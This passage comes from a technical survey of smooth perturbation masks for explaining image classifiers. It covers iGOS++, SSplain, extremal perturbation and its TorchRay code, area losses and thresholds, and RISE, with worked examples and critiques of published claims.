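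The best weights also depend on the search method. On a grid of 28 by 28 cells, Qi and colleagues got their best results with λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.2 for the 2017 search, but with values a hundred times larger for I-GOS. Published weights are therefore a poor guide when the network, grid or optimiser changes.

### Letting the mask change where the picture changes

Plain total variation charges the same for a mask edge in the middle of a clear sky as for one along the outline of a bird. In 2020, Khorram, Lawson and Li, in *iGOS++*, proposed a penalty that depends on the picture. They call it bilateral total variation, and *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) writes it as

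BTV = Σ exp(−(∇I)²/σ²)·|∇m|^β

Here ∇I is the difference between neighbouring pixels of the picture, and σ sets how large a difference counts as an edge. With brightness running from 0 to 1 and an illustrative σ of 0.1, the penalty is 96% of its usual value for neighbours that differ by 0.02, but less than 2% for those that differ by 0.2. The mask can therefore end sharply at the bird's outline with little penalty, but breaking up the sky still incurs almost the full penalty.

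The change matters most for masks at full resolution, where artefacts are the greatest danger. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations* reports that artefacts had been one of the main barriers to making such masks. iGOS++ also optimises a deletion mask and an insertion mask together and adds noise to the image during the search, so its results do not isolate the effect of the new penalty.

An X-ray case shows why the extra resolution can be useful. For a network trained to detect COVID-19 from more than 10,000 chest X-rays, some iGOS++ heat maps highlighted letters printed on the film. When the researchers blurred everything in an X-ray except the letters, the network still predicted COVID-19. Removing the letters from the data considerably improved the network's performance on new images. The coarser Grad-CAM heat map had highlighted only the general area of the chest, and a mask with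 50-pixel ramps would probably have missed the letters too.

Bilateral total variation makes masks look more convincing, partly because of the image rather than the network. It penalises mask edges less along outlines in the image, so a mask will tend to follow an object's contour even if the classifier uses only something near the middle of the object. An accurate silhouette is therefore weak evidence that the classifier responds to the whole shape. The penalty is also weak wherever most neighbouring pixels differ, as in fur or gravel. The mask can scatter more freely in these areas, which also contain plenty of fine texture for the network to respond to.

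### Smooth masks for blood vessels

A wide mound is poorly suited to thin, continuous evidence such as blood vessels. *SSplain* explains a network that detects retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies that can cause blindness. Doctors judge its severity by how wide and twisted the retina's blood vessels are. The network receives 224-by-224-pixel images that show only the vessels on a black background.

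*SSplain* plays a version of the preservation game in which removed pixels turn black. It minimises the classification loss (cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability) plus a total variation penalty with an exponent of 1. This choice fits the subject, since with β = 3 the cheapest ramp could easily be wider than a vessel. Three conditions are limits and not penalties:

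- At most a fixed number of mask values may differ from zero. For the retina this is half the number of vessel pixels.
- Every value must lie between 0 and 1.
- The mask must be zero outside the vessels.

The limit on size replaces λ₁, so there is one fewer weight to set. But a gradient cannot enforce a limit on the number of non-zero values, because that number jumps as soon as a value leaves zero. *SSplain* therefore uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into easier ones that work on separate copies of the mask. In each round, gradient descent improves the main copy on the loss and the smoothness penalty, while an extra term pulls it towards two other copies. One of these keeps only the largest values, up to the allowed number, and sets the rest to zero. The other clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. If the values are 0.9, 0.4, 1.2 and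 −0.1 and the limit is two, the size copy becomes 0.9, 0, 1.2, 0 and the range copy becomes 0.9, 0.4, 1, 0. The method also keeps a running total of the differences between the main copy and the other two, which strengthens the pull in the next round. After 50 rounds it returns the main copy, which meets the limits only as closely as it matches the other two copies.

On 100 test pictures, *SSplain* had better deletion and insertion results than nine other methods, including extremal perturbation, and its highest-ranked pixels formed longer connected stretches of vessel. Those pixels also matched the wide and twisted vessels more closely, although neither property appears in the objective. Removing either the size limit or the smoothness penalty made the results worse. The method took about 30 seconds per picture, compared with 222 seconds for extremal perturbation, which ran for 400 iterations.

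The agreement with medical knowledge comes partly from the method itself, which confines the mask to the vessels and sets its starting values in proportion to the brightness of the picture. When the search instead started from a value of 1 on every vessel pixel, the masks were less sparse and less smooth, and they did worse on every measure, including width and twistedness, even after 400 rounds. The network also has some influence, because the masks changed when the researchers replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer.

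*SSplain* also depends on an earlier program to extract the vessels correctly, and its advantage narrows on other kinds of picture. It led every comparison on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, it had the best insertion results, but two simpler methods beat it on deletion. One of them slides a blank patch across the picture and records how the output changes.

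## Building masks that are smooth by construction

A total variation penalty discourages rough masks, but the search can still produce one if it improves the class score enough. Fong and colleagues removed that possibility in 2019 by searching over parameters on a coarse grid instead of the mask's pixels. A fixed formula turns these parameters into a full-size mask that is smooth whatever their values.

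### Averages and maxima

The obvious formula is ordinary convolution, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the parameters around it:

m(u) = (1/Z)·Σ_v k(u − v)·q(v)

Here u is a pixel, v runs over the grid positions, and q(v) is the parameter at v, with a value between 0 and 1. The kernel k is a bump that gives parameters near u more weight, and Z is the sum of its weights.

For a single row of pixels, the kernel (0.5, 1, 0.5) gives Z = 2. If one parameter is 1 and the rest are 0, averaging produces the mask 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, so the pixel whose own parameter is 1 is only half kept. Its mask value reaches 1 only if every parameter under the kernel is 1, so an averaged mask cannot fully keep anything smaller than the kernel. The blur in the 2017 method has the same weakness.

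Leaving out the division by Z fixes this case, since a single parameter of 1 now gives 0.5, 1, 0.5. But three 1s in a row give 2 in the middle, which is too large. Clipping the result at 1 would keep it in range, but a clipped pixel has no gradient for the search to follow.

Fong and colleagues take the largest weighted parameter instead of the sum, an operation they call max-convolution:

m(u) = max_v k(u − v)·q(v)

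A single parameter set to 1 gives mask values of 0.5, 1, 0.5, and three in a row give 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 0.5. The mask can now reach 1 anywhere and still has sloping edges.

### The lemma and its proof

Suppose the parameters and the kernel all lie between 0 and 1, and the kernel equals 1 at its centre. Fong and colleagues prove two things about the resulting mask:

- The mask value at a grid position is at least as large as the parameter there and never exceeds 1. A parameter of 1 therefore gives a mask value of exactly 1.
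- If the kernel never changes by more than K per pixel of distance, neither does the mask.

The first part follows from the definition. The maximum is at least q(u), because the candidate at v = u is k(0)·q(u) = q(u). It is at most 1, because each candidate is a product of numbers no greater than 1.

For the second part, take two pixels u and u′ with m(u) ≥ m(u′), and let w be the grid position that supplies the maximum at u. Then m(u) = k(u − w)·q(w). The same position is also a candidate at u′, so m(u′) ≥ k(u′ − w)·q(w). Subtracting gives

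m(u) − m(u′) ≤ q(w)·[k(u − w) − k(u′ − w)] ≤ K·‖u − u′‖

The last step uses q(w) ≤ 1. *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) gives essentially this proof, but with some of the indices mixed up.

The 2019 paper notes that ordinary convolution also limits the slope, so the advantage of taking the maximum comes from the first part of the lemma. The lemma does not guarantee that a parameter of 0 gives a mask value of 0. In the example, the neighbours of the kept pixel have parameters of 0 but mask values of 0.5. Max-convolution therefore spreads kept regions outwards and fills narrow gaps between them.

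### The soft maximum

A true maximum is awkward for gradient descent. Only one parameter determines the value of each pixel, so only that parameter receives a gradient from it, and the search learns nothing about the others. Fong and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours large values:

smax(f) = Σ f_i·exp(f_i/T) / Σ exp(f_i/T)

The f_i are the candidates k(u − v)·q(v), and T is a temperature. The result approaches the maximum as T falls towards 0 and the plain average as T grows. The conference version by Fong and colleagues plots masks for T = 3, 1/3 and 1/30. With the candidates 0, 1 and 0, these temperatures give 0.41, 0.91 and almost exactly 1.

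The experiments use 1/T ≈ 20. If the candidates are 1 and 0.95, their exponential weights are in the ratio 1 to e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, and

smax = (1 + 0.95 × 0.368) / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.987

To see how this affects the search, write w_i for candidate i's share of the exponential weight. Differentiating gives

∂smax/∂f_i = w_i·[1 + (f_i − smax)/T]

The candidate 1 now receives a gradient of 0.93 and the candidate 0.95 receives 0.07, where a true maximum would give 1 and 0. But the gradient is shared this way only for near-ties. If the second candidate is 0.9, its gradient is −0.09, because raising it also increases its weight, which lowers the average by more than its higher value raises it. The gradient is wrongly negative for any candidate more than T below the soft maximum, although it soon becomes negligible for smaller candidates.

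The lemma holds only for the true maximum, and both of its parts fail for the soft version. The deviations from the lemma are easiest to measure with the kernel and grid in the published code.

### The kernel and grid in TorchRay

Both versions of the 2019 paper print the kernel as k(z) = exp(max{0, z − 1}²/4). This cannot be right, because it grows with distance. At z = 3 it equals e ≈ 2.72, whereas the text describes a bump that is flat in the centre and then decays. A minus sign is missing. The code that accompanies the paper belongs to a library called TorchRay, and Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* uses

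k(z) = exp(−2·max(0, z − 0.5)²), with z = distance / σ

The code's form is the one to copy. The printed formula is missing a minus sign, and its constants also differ from the code's, so restoring the sign alone does not reproduce the code's curve. If both curves are scaled to have the same flat centre as the code's default, the corrected printed curve falls to half its height at 28 pixels and the code's at 23.

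By default σ is 21 pixels and the grid step is 7. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the code builds the mask as follows:

1. Set up a grid of 32 by 32 parameters, all equal to 1 at the start.
2. For each pixel, collect a 9 by 9 window of parameters around it and multiply each by the kernel's value at its distance.
3. Combine the 81 products with the soft maximum at 1/T = 20.
4. Crop a margin of 21 pixels, which the code adds to avoid border effects.

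The code measures distances in pixels of the full image, so it enlarges and smooths the mask in a single operation. The kernel weights depend only on the grid, so the code computes them once.

A single parameter of 1 fully keeps a disc 21 pixels across, surrounded by a fading rim. The mask values across the disc and rim add up to about 3% of the picture's area. If two parameters 42 pixels apart are both 1, the mask value halfway between them is still about 0.6, so the mask cannot cleanly remove a narrow strip between two kept regions.

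When all 1,024 parameters start at 1, the soft maximum gives a mask value of about 0.985 at a grid point, where the lemma requires 1. The soft maximum is also most useful at this starting position, because the nine parameters under the kernel's flat centre around that grid point all tie for the maximum, and each receives roughly an eighth of the gradient.

The mask violates the slope bound by a larger margin. Fong and colleagues chose the window size assuming that parameters farther away than σ have no effect. This is true of a flat disc of radius σ, a kernel that remains in the code only as a disabled line. The kernel in use still has a value of 0.61 at that distance, so the window cuts it off well above zero. The following values, calculated from the code's defaults, describe the mask along a line going straight up or left from a single parameter of 1.

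| Distance in pixels | Mask value with a true maximum and no cut-off | Mask value in TorchRay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 21 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 27 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 28 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0 |

The kernel's steepest slope is 0.058 per pixel, which is the lemma's limit for the mask's slope. TorchRay's mask falls by 0.074 between 27 and 28 pixels because of the soft maximum, and by 0.16 over the next pixel because of the window. On the other two sides, the window cuts the mask off at 35 pixels, where it is already close to 0.

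With a blurred fill, the jump probably does little harm, since the blur is 17 pixels wide at a mask value of 0.16 and 20 pixels wide at 0. The jump matters more with TorchRay's other fill, black, where it puts a faint straight edge into the picture. A larger window would remove the jump, but users have to make that change themselves because Facebook Research archived the TorchRay repository in September 2021. TorchRay's licence does not allow commercial use.

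### The pyramid of blurred pictures

Before the search, the code prepares a set of progressively blurred copies of the image, called a perturbation pyramid. At each step it looks up the pixels it needs in these copies, because blurring every pixel by its own width, σ_max·(1 − m), would be slow.

TorchRay makes eight copies of the image, with blur widths that fall from 20 pixels to 0 in equal steps of about 2.9. A mask value of 0.5 lies halfway between the copies with widths 11.4 and 8.6, so the code averages the two to approximate a blur width of 10.

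The pyramid also makes the gradient for a mask value depend on the difference between the two neighbouring copies that the code mixes. At the start, when the mask is close to 1, the search therefore responds only to detail that the weakest blur removes. If the code instead mixed the original with one heavily blurred copy, the gradient would depend on the full difference between them at every step.

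Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) chose the simple mixture in *Extremal Contours*. They argue that a fixed blur makes the search easier and avoids artefacts that depend on the mask, but they report no experiment comparing a fixed blur with a pyramid.

### A guarantee compared with a penalty

Max-convolution removes fine patterns that total variation only penalizes. Suppose the grid parameters form a checkerboard of ones and zeros. Every pixel is within 7 pixels of a parameter equal to 1, and the kernel is flat out to 10.5 pixels, so the true maximum produces a mask of 1 everywhere. A faint checkerboard of 1 and 0.95 disappears in the same way. The total variation penalty, with an exponent of 3, barely discouraged this faint pattern, but max-convolution keeps it out of the mask for any network or image, however much the pattern would raise the class score.

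The guarantee covers only the slope of the mask. It does not prevent coarse artefacts, such as those that large black squares produce. The kept region can also be split into separate spots, provided each is wide enough. With the default kernel width, however, a mask limited to 5% of the picture has room for only one complete spot.

Keeping separate regions is often an advantage. In the supplement, Fong and colleagues show masks for the first 60 images of the ImageNet validation set. The new masks pick out several objects of the same class, while the 2017 masks mark one connected region and are sometimes speckled or miss the object completely. But the comparison uses VGG16 for the new masks and GoogLeNet for the old ones, so some of the difference may come from the networks.

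The 2019 method still mildly favors compact masks. Its area loss compares the mask with an ideal mask of only zeros and ones, which a smooth mask cannot exactly match because its edges have intermediate values. A mask with a shorter boundary has fewer of these values, so the mismatch is smaller.

A method can also restrict its masks by construction without making them smooth. XRAI, another method from 2019, builds its masks from superpixels, small patches whose borders follow edges in the picture. It adds them one at a time until the mask reaches the permitted area. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, argues that smooth masks are preferable because the search can consider many more shapes and revise all of them as it goes. The argument is plausible, but Fong is comparing her own method with a rival and gives no measurements. However, superpixels follow an object's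 outline more closely than a kernel 21 pixels wide can.

By contrast, Karimzadeh and colleagues restrict the shapes much further. Their mask is the inside of a closed curve around a movable centre, and the curve's radius in each direction is a constant plus a sum of five waves. This takes 13 parameters instead of 1,024 and guarantees a single region without holes. The outline is smooth, but by the end of the search the mask value drops from 1 to 0 over a very short distance at the curve. Such a mask cannot represent a ring or a deep notch, and it fits elongated objects poorly.

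Karimzadeh and colleagues also claim that smoothing a low-resolution mask, as the 2019 method does, reduces fidelity. They don't test this, because they compare smoothed masks with contours rather than with unsmoothed versions of the same masks. On 100 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, the 2019 masks had a higher faithfulness score than the contours (0.091 against 0.050), although the confidence intervals overlap widely.

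In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) replace the grid with a small neural network that computes the mask from pixel coordinates, but they still smooth its output with a kernel filter of this type.

### The claim of no tunable settings

The 2019 abstract states that the area constraint and the smooth family "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". The documentation by Facebook Research and the code nevertheless contain many settings, including these:

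| Setting | TorchRay default | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel width σ | 21 pixels | Smallest spot and softness of edges |
| Grid step | 7 pixels | Number of parameters and memory use |
| Strongest blur | 20 pixels | Evidence left in removed regions |
| Blur levels | 8 | Accuracy of intermediate blurs |
| Inverse temperature 1/T | 20 | Closeness to the true maximum |
| Fill | Blur | What replaces removed pixels |
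| Game | Preservation | The question the mask answers |
| Objective | Class score | Whether rival classes count |
| Target area | 10% | Size of the mask |
| Search steps | 800 | How far the search gets |

The main function has no argument for the strongest blur or the temperature, so changing either means editing the code. The code flips the edited picture from left to right every second step unless the user turns this off. Some of its defaults differ from those in the paper, which used 1,600 steps.

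The claim is true in a narrow sense, because the new problem omits the 2017 weights for size and roughness, whose effect on a mask was hard to predict. A kernel width of 21 pixels has a clear meaning before the search begins, and that meaning is the same for every network. Sarpong and Commey likewise say that fixing the area avoids sensitivity to the size weight λ.

In practice, one weight remains because the code enforces the area with a penalty. Fong and colleagues argue that its value hardly matters as long as it is very large. In their paper, they raise it from 300 to 1,200 during the search, while the code multiplies it by about 16 over 800 steps.

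The claim is false for the method as a whole, because smoothness still has to be chosen, now through the kernel instead of a weight. Neither the 2019 paper nor its supplement compares kernel widths, so it is unclear how much the published masks depend on this choice. Karimzadeh and colleagues provide a little more evidence about blur. They found their contours robust to blur widths between 10 and 30 pixels, but a curve with 13 parameters can change in fewer ways than a grid with 1,024, so the result may not apply to grid masks.

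If the grid step is small enough, it matters less than the kernel width. With σ at 21 pixels, a step of 14 would need only 256 parameters and would still let the true maximum produce a mask of 1 everywhere. A step of 4 would place regions more precisely but would not allow smaller spots, and it would require 3,136 parameters and a window of 225 instead of 81.

Since σ is measured in pixels, its effect also depends on the size of the picture. At 448 by 448 pixels, a default spot covers a quarter as much of the picture as it does at 224 by 224, and the grid has four times as many parameters. Keeping the same smoothness relative to the picture requires doubling σ (to 42), the step (to 14) and the strongest blur.

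## Choosing the size of a smooth mask

Smoothness puts no limit on size. A mask that keeps the whole picture is perfectly smooth and scores well, so the search also needs a reason to leave things out. In place of the 2017 size penalty, Fong and colleagues choose the area a beforehand, as a share of the picture, and leave the search only the score to maximise:

m_a = the mask with the highest f_c(m) among smooth masks of area a

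A 10% mask then covers the same share of every picture, which makes scores comparable between two regions or two versions of a method.

### The area loss

Fixing the sum of the mask values would not ensure that the mask fully keeps the target share of pixels. With ten pixels and a target of 20%, a mask of 0.2 everywhere sums to 2, the same as a mask that fully keeps two pixels and removes the rest. Counting the values close to 1 would exclude the uniform mask, but a gradient search needs a softened count, which requires choosing how much to soften it.

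Fong and colleagues avoid both problems by sorting the mask values from lowest to highest and comparing them with a reference list r_a, which consists of zeros followed by the right number of ones:

R_a(m) = Σ (sorted m − r_a)²

For ten pixels and a target of 20%, the reference list is eight zeros and two ones.

| Sorted mask values | Sum | Area loss |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 0s, two 1s | 2 | 0 |
| Nine 0s, one 1 | 1 | 1 |
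| Seven 0s, three 1s | 3 | 1 |
| Ten values of 0.2 | 2 | 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6 |
| Six 0s, then 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 2 | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.2 |

In the last row, the gradient of the loss pushes 0.7 and 0.9 towards 1, and 0.1 and 0.3 towards 0. The formula does not use the pixels' positions, but the sort records which pixel each value came from, so each change is applied to the right pixel in the mask.

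### Soft edges and exact areas

A smooth mask cannot reach zero loss because of its soft edge. Suppose that edge is a linear ramp, so that the pixels in the band around the region have values spread evenly from 0 to 1. At best, the loss compares the lower half of them with 0 and the upper half with 1. The average squared error in the band is then

2·∫₀^½ t² dt = 1/12

The unavoidable loss is therefore about one twelfth of the number of pixels in the band.

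A disc covering 10% of a 224 by 224 picture has 5,018 pixels, a radius of 40 pixels and a circumference of 251. If its edge is ten pixels wide, the edge contains about 2,510 pixels, half as many as the disc, and the loss is about 209. A sharp-edged mask with 209 pixels too many would have the same loss and cover 10.4% of the picture, so the conflict is small when measured as an error in area.

The leftover loss matters more through the weight λ on the area loss. Fong and colleagues expect λ to have little effect once it is very large, but the leftover loss never disappears, and it grows with the length of the boundary. Two equal discs with the same total area as the first disc have a boundary √2 times as long, so their loss is 296. Fong and colleagues welcome this preference for compact regions in their supplement.

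The strength of the preference depends on the implementation. The printed loss sums over pixels, so at λ = 300 the single disc would incur a penalty of about 63,000 points, compared with class scores of a few dozen. Facebook's code takes an average instead, and the published experiments presumably did too. With the code's weights, the difference in penalty between one disc and two equals 0.4 points of class score at the first step and about 6 at the last. The score axis in the paper's plot for a porcupine runs from 0 to 35, so 6 points could well determine whether a mask shows one animal or two. However, the mask's regions may be settled long before the weight gets that high.

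The code also computes the area loss before cropping the margin, on a mask of 260 by 260 pixels. The default target of 10% is therefore 6,760 pixels, which is 13.5% of a 224 by 224 picture if the region lies well inside it. To cover 10% of the visible picture, the target would need to be about 7.4%.

### Looser limits on area

The area loss penalises a mask for being too small as well as too large. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) prove in *Disentangling Where and When* that this forces the mask to fill its whole budget as λ grows, with the gap between the mask's area and the budget shrinking in proportion to 1/λ. A simple picture then gets as large a mask as a complicated one. Their loss for explaining video classifiers counts a sorted value only where it exceeds the reference. In the ten-pixel example, keeping one pixel now has zero loss, while keeping three still has a loss of 1.

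Their masks settled at roughly a fifth of the budget on two collections of kitchen videos. With one of the two networks they tested, keeping only those pixels preserved the original prediction in at least 97% of clips. The full method also differs from its competitors in other ways, but Vasu and colleagues changed only the area loss of an older method. The insertion score rose from 0.53 to 0.61 and the deletion score fell from 0.56 to 0.52, a modest improvement.

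A one-sided loss adds no penalty for any size under the budget, so the final size also depends on the starting mask and the other penalties. The final mask is therefore not necessarily the smallest sufficient region.

*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) sets a minimum and a maximum area. It penalises the mask if too few values reach 1 or too many rise above 0. Neither penalty applies to values ranked between the two limits, which leaves room for a soft edge. The disc above fully keeps 7.7% of the picture and its edge ends at 12.7%, so it would incur neither penalty with limits of 7% and 13%. A separate penalty on the average mask value pulls the region towards the lower limit, but its weight again has to be balanced against the score.

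Karimzadeh and colleagues compute the area of their contours directly from the curve, so they need no sorting. By default they let the size vary and adjust the penalty on it during the search. The penalty's weight is 1/(1 − s), capped at 5, where s is the similarity between the network's internal descriptions of the masked picture and the original. The weight is 2 at a similarity of 0.5 and reaches the cap at 0.8. The pressure to shrink the contour is therefore strongest when the masked picture preserves most of what the network extracts from the original.

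### The extremal perturbation

With a fixed area, the user still has to decide which area to show. Fong and colleagues run the search at several areas and select the smallest that reaches a threshold Φ₀:

a* = min { a : f_c(m_a) ≥ Φ₀ }

The mask at a* is the extremal perturbation. The threshold can be any fraction of the score for the unedited picture, and the paper's experiments use the full score.

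| Setting | Paper | TorchRay code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | All 1 | All 1 |
| Search method | Gradient descent, momentum 0.9 | The same, with learning rate 0.01 |
| Steps | 1,600 | 800 |
| Weight λ | 300, doubled after one third and two thirds of the steps | 300, multiplied by 1.0035 at every step |
| Areas | 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% | 10% |
| Threshold Φ₀ | Score of the unedited picture | None |

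The code returns a mask and its score history for each area on the user's list. It does not select a*, so users have to compare the scores with the threshold themselves.

The sweep is informative even without a threshold. At 5%, the masks for VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, picked out the fretboard of a banjo and the tusk of an elephant. By 20% they covered much more of each object. Each search starts afresh, so the 5% region need not lie inside the 20% region. When it does, that is mild evidence that both searches worked.

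The supplement shows extremal masks for 58 ImageNet validation pictures. Three have an area of 5%, 17 have 10%, 27 have 20% and 11 have 40% or more. The mask for one picture of a vulture has an area of 20%, and the mask for another has 80%. The sweep tried only six areas, so "20%" means that 10% was too little and 20% was enough. The true minimum could lie anywhere in between.

### Whether a smaller mask could do as well

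Fong and colleagues conclude from a* that "any smaller mask does not result in an equally large response". Taken literally, this claim is too broad. It would mean we could infer from one mask that every smaller region falls short of the threshold.

The area a* is the smallest at which a smooth mask succeeds. Smooth masks are a subset of all masks, so the smallest successful unrestricted mask is no larger than a*, and in practice it is probably often smaller. Carter and colleagues found that scattered pixels covering an average of 9.1% of an ImageNet picture were enough for Inception v3, another convolutional network, to keep at least 90% confidence. The supplement's smooth masks mostly cover 10% or 20%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the networks, fills and thresholds differ. However, even smaller scattered subsets may exist, because the fast search that found these can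 return larger sets than the exhaustive version.

The claim also assumes that the search found the best mask at every smaller area, but gradient descent from a single starting point may not find it. If the 10% search gets stuck on a poor region, the sweep moves on to 20% and gives an a* that is too large.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, show how much the search method can matter. They divided each picture into 49 patches and looked for the fewest patches that kept 90% of VGG's original confidence. Their beam search extends a few promising combinations by one patch each round and keeps the best results. It succeeded with ten patches or fewer on about 80% of ImageNet validation pictures, while ranking the patches by Grad-CAM or I-GOS heat maps succeeded on only about 50%. Extremal perturbation might do better than I-GOS because it optimises a separate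 mask for each area, but no similar test of it seems to exist.

Comparing each mask with random regions of the same area is a quick partial check. Karimzadeh and colleagues did this with circles when they varied the area inside their contours from 10% to 70% of the picture. A mask has clearly failed if it does no better than an average random circle, but passing this check doesn't show that it is the best mask.

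The result therefore supports only the narrower claim that, with this fill and kernel, the search found no smooth mask that reached the threshold at the smaller areas tested.

### What the score curve says about the threshold

If hiding evidence can only lower the score, the best 20% region should score at least as high as the best 10% region. Fong and colleagues tested this on the ImageNet validation images and found that in 98.45% of them, the score never fell as the area grew. They conclude that the network mostly accumulates evidence steadily.

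The test covers only areas below a*, which makes it easy to pass when a* is small. If a* is 5% or 10%, the sweep contains at most one smaller area, so there is nothing to compare. This applies to 20 of the 58 pictures in the supplement. If those 58 are typical, about a third of all pictures passed automatically. The failure rate among the rest would then be about 2.4% instead of 1.55%, which is still low enough for the finding to hold.

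It also concerns only the best region at each size, so it is compatible with Kelly and Chockler's example, in which adding a few pixels changed the classifier's label from ladybug to newt. A different choice of extra pixels could have raised the ladybug score.

A steadily rising curve makes the threshold a predictable trade-off between mask size and score, since lowering Φ₀ a little either shrinks the mask or leaves it unchanged. If the curve went up and down, a* would be sensitive to which areas the sweep included. The test did not cover areas above a*, so it does not guarantee that the score stays above the threshold for larger masks.

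The full score is a less demanding threshold than it sounds, because a mask can reach it without finding all the evidence for the class. For the porcupine, keeping about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than keeping all of it. (The plot marks 10% and 20% but nothing between them, so the 15% seems to be where the line crosses the full score.) Something in the remaining 85% must have lowered the score, or else the blur raised it. Suppose a picture contains 30 points of evidence for a class and 6 points against it, for a total of 24. A region with 24 points for the class and none against it matches the whole picture's score but leaves out a fifth of the evidence for the class.

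The threshold should be a minimum, not an exact target. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 recognised a washbasin in the full photograph with a confidence of 0.6, but one region alone gave 0.757. To bring the confidence back down to 0.6, they had to include 82% of the picture, and the added pixels served mostly to lower the network's confidence.

Many researchers, including Shitole and colleagues, instead use 90% of the original output, as does *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*. Shitole and colleagues apply the percentage to the probability, where it has a clear meaning. It is arbitrary when applied to a class score. For example, if a class has a score of 20 and a probability of 0.95, lowering the score to 18 while the rival scores stay the same reduces the probability to 0.72. Adding 10 to every class score changes no probability, but 90% of the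 class's new score of 30 is 27, so the same rule lets the probability fall to 0.49.

Requiring the full score avoids this problem. If a lower threshold is preferable, it can be set on a scale where the fully blurred picture is 0 and the original is 1. The supplement uses this scale only for plotting. A threshold of 0.9 on this scale stays the same when every score shifts by a constant, though it still depends on the blur.

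Carter and colleagues found that, at every threshold they tried, the sufficient subsets were larger on average for correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures than for misclassified ones. An unusually small mask may therefore be a sign that the prediction is wrong. But a looser threshold also makes masks smaller, so mask sizes should be compared only at the same threshold.

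## Smooth masks from random sampling and from neural networks

The methods so far adjust a mask step by step for one picture, using gradients from inside the classifier. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) needs only the classifier's outputs. It covers the picture with thousands of random smooth masks, records the class probability for each, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the probability high. When ResNet50 reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, the resulting map showed that the network had mistaken the one black sheep for a cow.

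### Random grids

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, RISE makes each mask in three steps:

1. Fill a grid of 7 by 7 cells with zeros and ones at random, each with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which draws straight ramps between neighbouring cells.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, which shifts the mask by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

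The importance of pixel u is then

S(u) = Σ_i f_c(M_i)·M_i(u) / (N·E[M])

Here M_i is the i-th mask, N is the number of masks (4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50) and E[M] is the average mask value, 0.5. If the masks contained only zeros and ones, S(u) would be the average output over the masks that keep pixel u, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

In the four-pixel seal example, the score is 9 if face A is visible, 8 if only face B is, and 0 otherwise. These averages are then 9 for A, 8.5 for B and 6.5 for each water pixel. RISE therefore gives B almost as much importance as A, whereas the preservation mask left B out. The water pixels get 6.5 instead of 0 because a face is often visible when they are. Only the differences between pixels within a map are meaningful, and the map has no natural boundary between important and unimportant pixels.

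The map is smooth because the masks are smooth, although the formula has no penalty for roughness. Each mask takes about 37 pixels to rise from 0 to 1, and the map is, up to a constant factor, a weighted average of such masks, so it cannot be steeper than they are. Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not drawing each pixel independently. Slight changes to individual pixels can have adversarial effects on the score, and a 7 by 7 grid has only 2^49 possible patterns instead of 2^50,176, so fewer samples give a good estimate.

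The coarse grid limits the detail in the map. Suppose the output were proportional to the mask's value at a single pixel. Even with unlimited masks, the map would show a mound about 53 pixels wide at half its height, nearly a quarter of the picture's width. The smallest spot that TorchRay can draw with its default settings is about 46 pixels wide at half height, so the two methods have similar resolution.

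RISE doesn't search for masks, so it can't seek out patterns that exploit the network, like the swirls on the cup. Its masks can still mislead the network by accident, as the black squares did in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, because each one removes about half of the picture. RISE fades the picture gradually to the average colour, which probably weakens this effect without removing it.

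The other source of error is chance. About half the masks keep any given pixel, so with 8,000 masks its importance is an average over roughly 4,000 outputs. If the output varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of s, the error is about s/√4,000, or 0.016s, and halving it takes four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation and that its maps are sometimes noisy, especially when the objects in a picture differ in size. This noise is itself a sum of smooth masks, so it appears as broad patches that are easier to mistake for evidence than the speckle produced when a free search goes wrong.

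Even so, RISE did well in its authors' tests. On ResNet50 it scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

### What smoothing contributes to random sampling

RISE combines a grid, a smoothing step, a sampling rule and a formula for dividing the credit, so its results don't show which of these matters. Pihlgren and Främling varied them separately in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024). They tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), running the networks close to a billion times.

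They divided each picture either into a 7 by 7 grid or into about 49 superpixels, and softened the segment borders with bilinear interpolation or a Gaussian blur 10 pixels wide. They then computed the credit w_s of each segment s with one of these formulas:

- RISE's formula takes the average output when the segment is kept.
- Prediction difference analysis (PDA) takes the original output minus the average output when the segment is removed.
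- LIME fits a linear model that predicts the output from the list of kept segments, and uses its weights.
- SHAP fits the same model but gives some masks more influence, so that the weights approach Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain.

Finally, they either gave every pixel the credit of its segment or spread the credit smoothly:

w(u) = Σ_s w_s·M_s(u) / Σ_s M_s(u)

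M_s(u) is the softened mask of segment s at pixel u. A pixel midway between segments with credits of 0.8 and 0.2 gets 0.5.

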